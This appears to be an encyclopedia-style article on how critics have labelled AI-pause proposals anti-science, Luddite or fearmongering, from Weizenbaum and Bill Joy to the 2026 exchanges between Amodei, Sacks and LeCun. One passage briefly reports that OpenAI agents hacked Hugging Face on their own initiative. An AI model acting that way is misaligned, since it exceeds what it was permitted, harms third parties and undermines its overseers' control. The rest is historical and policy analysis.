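# Accusations of anti-science, Luddism and fearmongering in the debate over pausing AI research

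## What does it mean to call a proposed pause "anti-science"?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some company executives have asked AI developers to pause or slow work on their most capable systems. Critics answer many of these requests by arguing that a pause would not work, would sacrifice too much or would let China take the lead. Some critics also attack the people asking, calling them Luddites, obscurantists, fearmongers, cultists or enemies of science. These accusations, referred to here as the anti-science charge, are older than the dispute over AI. They came up in the arguments over human cloning and over gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a virus or other organism new or stronger properties.

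A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research, whether researchers adopt it themselves or a government imposes it. A permanent ban has no end date. In 2026, people began using "pacing" to mean slowing the development of the most advanced AI without stopping it.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied on social media the same weekend. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, quoted his reply with approval. Sacks told Amodei to go ahead and stop, and to drop the pretence that this required anyone's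 permission, a suspension of antitrust law or a new approval process for models. He also told Amodei to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic." In July, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Sacks argued that, after this, any AI company facing lawsuits over cyberattacks would find it good business to trade some power for reliability. The editorial added that Americans "will not tolerate a phony", and recalled that President Truman had dismissed Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted international control of atomic energy, as a "crybaby scientist".

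Sacks argued that a company that can slow down alone needs no exemption from competition law, and readers can assess that argument without knowing anything about Amodei. Sacks's remark about altruism, even if entirely true, has no bearing on the case for slowing down. Amodei had expected something like it. His essay lists the accusations that Anthropic's warnings already attract: hype, "doomerism" ("doomer" is mostly pejorative slang for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or something close to it) and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own advantage.

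### Four claims in one accusation

Neither Sacks nor the editors used the word "anti-science", and critics of a pause seldom make the accusation so directly. They usually make one or more of four claims, about the proposers' motive, method and standing, and about the consequences of what they say. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made all four in the autumn of 2026, so his remarks help to distinguish them.

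The claim about motive is that people who propose a pause have reasons other than the ones they give. The hidden reason is fear of technology in the classic version and money in Sacks's. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun thinks people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement preoccupied with the dangers of AI, and he described its followers inside the labs as suffering from "paranoia".

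The charge about method is that the proposers ignore evidence or replace it with speculation. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, in Seoul on October 12, called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that current systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will appear all at once. The first argument does not really address Amodei's worry about what a swarm of AI agents might do to the internet in six to twelve months' time. The second does, and it is a claim that people can check.

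Some of LeCun's other remarks are only about the proposers themselves. In the interview with Forlini, he called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". The Chinese outlet 观察者网 reported in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) that on November 22 he described the circle around Amodei as a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself. These claims, if right, would mean that nobody needs to listen to the proposers.

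The last argument is that warnings do damage. Forlini quotes LeCun as saying that talk of AI killing everyone is "incredibly destructive for everybody" because it terrifies the public and is dreadful marketing. This argument is usually accompanied by the claim that delay withholds benefits. Amodei agrees with that premise. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits.

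The four claims bear on a proposal in different ways. If the proposers have ignored the evidence, their proposal loses its support. Public fear and delayed cures are harms to weigh against whatever danger a pause would reduce. But a true warning frightens people as much as a false one, so the word "fearmongering", which means spreading more fear than the evidence warrants, assumes that the claim about method is correct. Listeners can use the proposers' motives and standing to judge how far to trust their word. This matters only when listeners have to rely on that word, which happens fairly often with AI because much of the evidence about the newest models is held by the companies that build them.

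The accusations can also conflict. In October LeCun portrayed Amodei as a deluded believer. In the November post, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026), he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. A person could conceivably be both a true believer and a schemer, but each accusation needs its own evidence.

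LeCun called this conduct "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. Obscurantism means deliberately keeping knowledge from people, so this is one of the most literal forms of the anti-science charge. But LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and was not criticizing a pause. Anthropic says it never sought to ban such models.

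### Anti-science, unscientific and mistaken

Scientific American's *The Antiscience Movement Is Escalating, Going Global and Killing Thousands* defines antiscience as rejecting "mainstream scientific views and methods", or putting unproven or knowingly deceptive ideas in their place, commonly to gain power or political advantage. Psychologists use the word more broadly, for responses to scientific information that range from ignoring it or making light of it to hating it. Both usages describe hostility towards science itself. A person who accepts every published result about a virus but thinks nobody should run the next experiment fits neither usage, because that person accepts the same findings as the experimenters and disagrees with them about what people ought to do.

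Antiscience is also a serious accusation. The same article ranks it with terrorism and nuclear proliferation as a threat to global security and calls for a counteroffensive. It lists attempts to discredit prominent scientists as one sign of antiscience. Applied strictly, that criterion would cover both people who attack Hinton and Bengio for their warnings and people who attack LeCun for his lack of worry, so it does little to distinguish the two sides of this dispute.

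"Unscientific" is a weaker criticism than "anti-science". It applies to a claim that someone has not supported with evidence, or could not, and people who love science often make such claims. An estimate of the probability of human extinction is unscientific in this sense if there is no method behind it, and so is an unsupported assurance that the probability is zero.

A claim can be mistaken even when it comes from careful work. Amodei's criticism of the 2023 pause idea is a decent example of calling a proposal mistaken without attacking its supporters. Amodei writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology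 by experimenting on bacteria. A supporter of the 2023 pause could reply that governments needed the time even if laboratories did not. The two could then argue about that without first having to defend their character.

### Who the Luddites were

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s in the name of a leader called Ned Ludd. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, they smashed the machines that realistically threatened to put them out of work, but did not want to stop all innovation in their industry. Petitioners of the time asked how unemployed men were to feed their families, and to what trade they should now apprentice their children. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in the article, thinks these were reasonable questions. Mechanisation eventually raised living standards in Britain, but it is far from clear that typical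 workers gained anything in the early decades, and the workers it hurt most were often those who had spent years learning a skill.

Parliament treated machine-breaking as a crime rather than as part of a debate about progress. It had made the practice punishable by transportation to a penal colony as early as 1721, and the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812 allowed the death penalty.

The Luddites had an economic grievance, and for many skilled workers it was correct. As a modern insult, "Luddite" means a person who opposes technology as such, which recalls the machine-breaking but omits the grievance. Neither meaning fits most advocates of an AI pause well. The Luddites knew what the machines did and objected to who would bear the losses, whereas people who fear losing control of AI are arguing about a harm that has not happened yet. An illustrator who objects to image generators is much closer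 to the original Luddites.

Not every alarm about technology deserves respect. The ACM Ubiquity article protests against a mock "Luddite Award" that a Washington think tank gave to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others for their warnings about AI. But it grants that some fears, such as those about vaccination, are unsupported or bogus, and says the honest response is to point out the errors.

### What the AI proposals asked for

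The proposals called anti-science would stop very different things. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, urging AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "profound risks to society and humanity", as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This was a pause in the strict sense, with a limit on how powerful new systems could be and an end date. Labs could have kept using GPT-4 and training weaker systems.

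Two months later, Hinton, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't ask for a pause, but Goudarzi notes that the linguist Emily Bender still questioned the signers' motives, accusing "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft and wasted energy.

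The institute's next appeal, in October 2025, was for a conditional ban. More than 1,000 signers, including Hinton and Bengio, wanted nobody to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people at nearly every cognitive task, until two conditions were met. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and that there must be "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, denied that this was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell has a point, because the prohibition would lift once developers met the conditions. But it has no end date, and a critic could fairly answer that a field this divided may never reach consensus. A critic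 can hardly say that the signers rejected science, since they made scientists' agreement one of the two conditions.

Amodei's September essay is a proposal for a slowdown. It states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei gives two reasons for acting now: AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a group of agents could misbehave. The plan has three steps:

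- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee would have. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

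Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He then set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Some people who worry about AI found the essay too cheerful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

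The sequel also reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. Both that article and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) call the change a delay, while a post on the forum LessWrong is titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). "Paused" is defensible, because one company had voluntarily and temporarily held back one defined kind of work. Its chief executive announced this small pause in the same essay in which he rejected a pause for the field.

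Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, asks for much more in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Work would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as competition allows.

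### Three people who want research to stop or slow

It is hard to claim that a scientist who asks for a pause in her own field fears technology, since she has spent her working life on it. Hinton and Bengio come close to this case. Their standing is also hard to attack, but it doesn't settle the question, because LeCun holds the same prize for the same body of work and disagrees with them. A scientist who calls for a pause may still have misjudged the evidence, and her warnings may frighten people for no good reason, but these are ordinary criticisms and don't make her an enemy of science. She might also have an interest in the pause, for instance if it would spare her own line of work and stop a rival's. Opponents of a pause can be suspected of having interests too. LeCun chairs a company, AMI Labs, and argues that robots need an entirely new kind of AI system.

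A citizen who wants a permanent ban on some kind of research because his religion forbids it may still accept all the findings. His objection contains no prediction, so no experiment could refute it. It is "unscientific" only in the sense that any moral conviction is, including the conviction that people ought to cure diseases. "Anti-science" would be a fair description if he denied results to help his cause, or if he objected to each new technology as it appeared.

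Survey data in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* support that second possibility, suggesting that for some people a worry about one technology may be "a smokescreen concealing a more generalised antipathy". Negative attitudes followed the same pattern whether or not the questions named a particular technology. The data also count against the idea that such people fear the unknown, since many of those who knew little believed they understood the science well. These are patterns among members of the public, so they can't show that a particular objector, let alone a specialist, is hostile to science in general.

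A company chief's call for rivals to slow down too is the hardest kind to attribute to fear of technology and the easiest to attribute to self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is currently winning, and that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could well suit the company in the lead. Karpf also opposes the race, which he calls a recipe for the worst outcomes, but he objects to the industry policing itself. He notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both welcomed the proposal. Their support is as consistent with shared alarm as with the cartel Sacks describes, so it does not help much in choosing between the two explanations.

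A company's motives are easier to judge when it accepts a disadvantage that its competitors don't share. Anthropic delayed its own training run with no promise that anyone would follow, even though, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That counts against a purely commercial motive, though not decisively, because a reputation for caution is also worth money to a firm that competes on safety. Outsiders don't need to settle the question of motive if they can inspect the evidence themselves, and the embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step would let some of them do so.

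## How was the charge used within AI before 2023?

Almost fifty years ago, AI researchers accused one of their own, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, of being anti-science. In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum had written Eliza, now recognised as the first chatbot. Eliza picked out keywords in what a user typed and reworked the sentence into a reply, so "I am unhappy" might get the response "How long have you been unhappy?" Smithsonian's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, on first trying the program, asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum, thought programs of this kind could treat patients. Weizenbaum detested the idea, and in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that "there are certain tasks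 which computers ought not be made to do".

### What Weizenbaum wanted researchers to give up

The book was about research as well as tasks. A contemporary review, RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, describes its purpose as showing that there are "certain kinds of research that ought not to be done". The clearest summary of the reasoning comes from a critic, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced 280 pages, with some misgivings, to three steps:

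1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan doubted that the first step was as simple as it looked, since people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, such as when they vote. The second step is a claim about the limits of machines, which a good enough machine might disprove. But Weizenbaum also said that computers should not do some tasks even if they could, so a program that performed those tasks well would not have changed his mind.

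He wanted scientists to renounce projects that "represent an attack on life itself", projects that put a machine in the place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. Each scientist was to consult an inner voice and find the courage to say no. He did not propose a law, or a pause, since he named no date or condition for starting again. Buchanan replied that almost any research interesting enough to find a use in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. He added that other people can't know what a scientist's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it does little to make them safer.

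### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's reply

John McCarthy, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop from which the term "artificial intelligence" comes, was at Stanford's AI laboratory by 1976. He titled his review of Weizenbaum's book *An Unreasonable Book*. According to Smithsonian, he called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and accused Weizenbaum of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude. He linked its view of science to Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, three well-known critics of technological society. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) also complained that McCarthy had repeatedly attributed the book's positions to the "new left", the radical politics of the 1960s student and antiwar movements, and had warned "the outside observer" that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book.

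McCarthy also had an argument beyond these attacks on motive. He was frightened by the idea that scientists should avoid research because it gives an "obscene" picture of human beings, since officials could stretch so vague a word to cover whatever they disliked. Weizenbaum had written that people with a firm sense of their own identity "do not need to ask what they should do". McCarthy found this menacing because he thought only a priesthood could apply it to a particular case. When he reviewed the book again for Physics Today in January 1977, he complained that Weizenbaum condemned some hypotheses and experiments without claiming that they were dangerous or would fail. McCarthy argued that once such choices become concrete, people have to discuss them in terms of costs and benefits. He compared the moral pressure on computer science to the religious pressure on biology in Darwin's time.

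McCarthy was in substance making the anti-science charge, since he accused Weizenbaum of wanting research to conform to a creed. But this was almost the opposite of a charge of fearmongering, because McCarthy objected that Weizenbaum had not argued from danger at all. McCarthy also accepted limits on what researchers may build. He observed that computers should not do a task that nobody ought to do, and Weizenbaum agreed. They differed over whether anything could be wrong with a machine therapist that worked. McCarthy wrote that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and that a patient treated by a machine learns to see himself as an object.

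McCarthy came closest to accusing Weizenbaum of scaremongering in a dispute about speech recognition. He took Weizenbaum's book to say that the Pentagon paid for this research in order to listen in on telephone calls, and called the suggestion "biased, baseless, false", and seemingly a product of political malice. Weizenbaum denied having written it. He had described the Pentagon's aim as an automated battlefield, and had added, as his own opinion, that governments would use the technology for snooping if they got it. He cited a New York Times report from August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already intercepting virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. Weizenbaum thought that telephone calls had escaped only because machines could not yet recognise speech. His forecast was reasonable, and McCarthy's reply was mostly about Weizenbaum's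 politics.

Weizenbaum answered McCarthy's list of the book's main points one at a time. He denied saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence, but that this intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's. He did not think that science gives people a wrong view of life, only an impoverished one when they treat it as the sole legitimate view. To show that people have other sources of knowledge, he asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know who his father was. In reply to the complaint that he called people bad, he said that he reserved the word for people like Hitler and Himmler, although he did apply it to the Department of Defense. He found some colleagues' views dangerous, but wrote that people should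 discuss such views rather than suppress them.

He was angriest at being associated with the "new left" and with Mumford, Roszak and Ellul. He wrote that "new left" was being used as "pinko" and "commie" had been in an earlier generation, and asked whether McCarthy had a logical calculus proving that every idea of the three writers was wrong. He also denied idealising primitive life. He called this accusation "a cheap shot" and said technological enthusiasts often level it at anyone who mentions a loss that technology has brought. He wanted people to understand those losses and reduce the ones they found too great, and saw "nothing anti-technological, anti-scientific, or anti-intellectual in that".

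McCarthy was right about Weizenbaum's intellectual associates. Weizenbaum corresponded with Mumford, who recommended the book. This connection helps place the book's ideas, but it doesn't show that any of them is false. McCarthy's charge also had more basis than the reply suggests. The book likens society's dependence on science to a drug habit, with science gradually turning into a slow-acting poison. A reader could fairly find hostility to science in that passage, and the reply takes a noticeably milder position.

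### Obscurantism, anti-rationalism and "sophisticated magic"

Other scientists who disliked the book made narrower complaints. Benjamin Kuipers, another AI researcher, thought Weizenbaum had raised some important concerns but obscured them with harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against people in the field. Buchanan complained of "backbiting" but recommended the book for "discussion and contemplation", since it raised questions that all scientists need to answer.

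Buchanan found a "distressing undercurrent" of "anti-rationalism" in Weizenbaum's comments on a moratorium that biologists had recently proposed for some recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms. Weizenbaum did not object to stopping the work, but he asked why the scientists felt obliged to give a reason when the duty to protect life should be reason enough. "Why does it have to be explained?" he wrote. Buchanan replied that the public and its legislators can't make informed decisions if scientists keep their reasons to themselves, whether they decide to halt research or to continue it. This was the best-founded criticism made in 1976, and it concerns what Weizenbaum wrote about reasons rather than his politics.

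Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics at Stanford, used the word "obscurantism" in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* for the belief that the human brain is fundamentally incomprehensible. He thought that beliefs like this do practical damage, and gave an example from his own field. In his view, biologists who held that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce had helped to delay the discovery of DNA's structure, which turned out to be remarkably simple. By his own account, the New York Times Book Review accepted the piece but, as far as he knew, never printed it. Lederberg (1976) emailed a version to McCarthy on March 19.

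Lederberg agreed with Weizenbaum on several practical matters. He wrote that nobody should trust a complex program just because its designers were clever, and that only experience could validate it. He accepted that machines able to interpret speech might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, though they might also free millions of office workers from transcription. He attributed Weizenbaum's attacks on colleagues more to enthusiasm than to malice. His main reservation was that he did not share Weizenbaum's "confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous". A scientist could question someone's judgement about risk in this way without doubting that they valued science. Lederberg and Buchanan were not neutral, since both had worked on DENDRAL, an early AI program for identifying molecules, but neither treated a wish to stop some research as proof of bad faith.

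Daniel Greenberger, a physicist at City College in New York, defended Weizenbaum and accused the AI researchers of being the poor scientists. In *Book-review complaint*, a letter to Physics Today, Greenberger (1977) wrote that asking McCarthy to review a book that criticised his own work was "letting the wolf tend the sheep". He denied that the book was a "debunker of science". He argued that the AI researchers began by denying that people have any attribute a computer cannot model. When someone objected that their models left out the important human qualities, they answered that no such qualities exist. Greenberger called this system "sophisticated magic" because no fact could count against it.

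The quarrel stayed personal. Weizenbaum told the New York Times in 1977 that he was a heretic, according to Smithsonian. In 1983 he reviewed a book by the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, and the three then traded insults in an exchange of letters. Feigenbaum and McCorduck joked about being compared to Goebbels and Stalin, and Weizenbaum answered that their letter offended his sense of "genuine human discourse".

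### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy was even harder to portray as an outsider to technology. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a leading computer company at the time, and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired, a magazine better known for enthusiasm about technology.

Unlike most of Weizenbaum's argument, Joy's was about danger. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industrial effort, so governments can hope to control them, but Joy thought that small groups, or even individuals, might be able to misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with little more than knowledge. He also thought that the products of these technologies, unlike bombs, might copy themselves, so an engineered germ or a machine could spread after its makers had lost control of it.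 He expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030.

His remedy was "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should not develop technologies that are too dangerous, and should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to avoid doing so. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents. He also wanted inspections to verify compliance, and a code of conduct under which scientists and engineers would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. Like Weizenbaum's renunciation, relinquishment had no end date, so it was closer to a selective ban than to a pause.

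Joy anticipated the Luddite charge. Early in the essay he quoted a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines, then revealed that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Joy condemned the crimes and granted that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, but wrote that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument".

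Critics still called Joy a neo-Luddite, and some called his position obscurantism. Joy had left himself open to the neo-Luddite charge by proposing limits on knowledge itself, which are more drastic than limits on products. In The American Spectator in 2001, George Gilder and Richard Vigilante treated the essay as a gift to the political left, much as McCarthy had attributed Weizenbaum's views to the new left. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that researchers were abandoning all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same techniques. Kurzweil was willing to give up narrowly defined technologies, such as machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, but thought that broad relinquishment would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground.

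John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote the more substantive reply, "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". Despite the rude title, they said at the outset that Joy was no Luddite and that people should listen to him. They thought he had tunnel vision because he treated each technology as though it developed alone, when in practice laws, markets, institutions and public protest shape what people build and how they use it. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear reactor in every home, while pessimists had expected a nuclear apocalypse. Both groups had failed to consider how society would shape the technology.

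Brown and Duguid then went through Joy's three technologies. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until public opposition forced the companies to retreat. Nanotechnology still existed mostly on paper, and robots were still very bad at anything that required social understanding. This reply disputes Joy's evidence, so someone who shared all his values could accept it. The example of modified food weakens it, though. The companies retreated because people had raised the alarm, and industry had often called those people Luddites. If public alarm is one of the social forces that keep a technology under control, then Joy's essay was an example of what Brown and Duguid said he had overlooked. They could still argue that he was wrong to propose relinquishment as the only realistic remedy.

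### The Luddite Award

By 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was giving an annual mock "Luddite Award" for the worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on December 21 and described a growing array of economic and ideological interests that opposed innovation. It said they had replaced their predecessors' sledgehammers with "something much more powerful: bad ideas". The unranked list began with "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" had a separate entry. Other nominees included states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, the paper industry, and Wyoming, listed for outlawing citizen science. Most of the nominees had little in common except that they had obstructed some product or practice.

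The AI alarmists came first among ten nominees in a month-long public vote, with 27 per cent of the votes. The result is very weak evidence of public opinion, because the voters were self-selected and most votes went to other nominees.

In its January 2016 announcement, ITIF described the winners as a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries who had "stirred fear and hysteria". It argued that talk of doom distracted people from the benefits of AI, and that panic could discourage public and private investment and so hold back productivity, jobs and wages. Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, said of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. But he objected that they had given "aid and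 comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society.

Apart from the name, Atkinson made a testable claim that frightening statements by famous people reduce support for research. He offered no figures for such an effect. He also did not try to show that the warnings were false. His argument needed to show this, because discouraging investment in something dangerous might be good.

Press coverage made it harder to tell what the winners had done. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, tied the award to an open letter against autonomous weapons, and reported that its text also warned of a superintelligence that might turn on its creators. That runs together different statements. Musk and Hawking had signed two open letters in 2015, both organised by the Future of Life Institute:

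| Letter | What the signers wanted | Did they want anything stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015, on research priorities | More research on making AI systems robust and beneficial | No |
| July 2015, on autonomous weapons | A ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control | Yes, one military use |

The January letter is hopeful and suggests that AI might help end disease and poverty. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed it, years before they fell out over how dangerous AI is. The July letter is about arms races, assassinations and ethnic killing, and does not mention superintelligence. Its signers shared one of ITIF's worries, since they feared that AI weapons would provoke a public backlash and deprive society of the technology's benefits. ITIF had nominated the campaign against killer robots separately, and that nominee lost.

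Musk's and Hawking's remarks outside the letters gave Atkinson better evidence. In 2014, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase Atkinson quoted, and Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. A critic could reasonably call these remarks alarmist, but neither man was asking researchers to stop.

The best-developed objection to the award appeared in ACM Ubiquity in February 2016. The article called the label an ad hominem and a dishonest way to curtail debate. It asked whether supporters of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, were also Luddites. It compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire mocked supposedly wasteful spending, often on scientific research, from 1975 to 1988. ITIF, a think tank that championed innovation, had thus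 borrowed a device that critics had long considered harmful to innovation. The article also made two personal attacks. It suggested that ITIF might be trying to please the technology companies that provided most of its funding, and it remarked that Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science that the writer knew of. The suggestion about funding is at least relevant to how far a reader should trust ITIF. But the remark about Atkinson repeats the fault the article complained about, since a person needs no scientific record to be right about investment.

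### From book reviews to a press release

The people accused in these three disputes had all built technology or done distinguished science, so critics could not easily call them ignorant. Critics instead linked them to a movement: the new left in 1976, the political left again in 2001, and a "neo-Luddite impulse" in 2016. Critics can make this kind of accusation even while admitting that the person is no Luddite, because it concerns whom the person helps. It is also very hard to disprove. Weizenbaum could deny that he wanted to return to a pretechnological age, but people who did want that could still enjoy his book.

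Over the forty years, the requests generally became milder, but the accusations became cruder. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce some research for good, and Joy wanted limits on the pursuit of knowledge. Most of the January 2015 signers wanted more research, but the best-known of them received a prize named after the Luddites. McCarthy, Buchanan and Lederberg had defended the freedom to inquire against a moral objection, in long reviews that engaged with the book. By 2016 the warnings were about catastrophe, and Atkinson was defending investment and growth. Fearmongering had become the natural accusation, and a think tank made it with a press release and a public vote.

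## Who calls AI pause proposals backward or alarmist, and what do they say?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause in AI research, which the scientists who won the Luddite Award in 2016 had not done. By the end of June, critics of such warnings were speaking of obscurantism, hysteria and fearmongering. These critics disagreed with one another about a lot. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought a pause would hold back knowledge. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought slowing AI would make people less prosperous and lead to some deaths. A group of researchers who had spent years criticising AI companies thought the letter helped those companies.

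### LeCun and the printing press

In an online conversation in April 2023, LeCun compared the pause to resistance to the printing press. He was speaking with Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, who also opposed the letter. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun's first reaction is that delaying research "smacks me of a new wave of obscurantism". He says the Catholic Church resisted the press because it feared that printing would destroy society, and adds, "And it did." By his account, people read the Bible for themselves, the Protestant movement followed, and Europe had religious wars for a couple of hundred years. But printing also spread science, rationalism and democracy, and LeCun judges the overall effect to have been good. He says the Ottoman Empire stopped the press to protect religious orthodoxy and its own power, and a region that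 had led the world in mathematics and science became "an intellectual backwater".

The argument behind this story has roughly four steps:

1. Printing gave ordinary people access to knowledge, which made them better able to think for themselves.
2. AI will do the same, because it amplifies human intelligence.
3. Authorities that restrict it therefore keep people ignorant, whatever reason they give.
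4. People can correct the bad side effects as they appear, as they did when they added better brakes and seat belts to cars.

A worried reader is most likely to reject the fourth step. LeCun told the audience that people should stop a product if a small trial reveals real harm, but that such harm is no reason to ban research. He saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference between AI and previous technological advances". Three years later, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quoted him as still finding "nothing qualitatively different" about AI.

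LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products as they regulate drugs and aircraft, and objected to regulating research and development. But in the same conversation he insisted that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, because the company no longer revealed how its systems worked. By that description, the pause would mostly have interrupted work that added little to public knowledge. He could reasonably answer that governments should step in when a company releases a product, not while it is training one, but that would not justify calling the signers obscurantists.

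By June 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was using the comparison against limits on who may use AI. Anthropic had delayed the general release of its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking abilities, and given it first to selected corporations. In June Anthropic also proposed a way to monitor an optional pause, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun, speaking that month at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" and told the story of the Church and the Ottomans again. He told anyone who would block the technology as dangerous, "you are being a medieval obscurantist, and I think that's insane."

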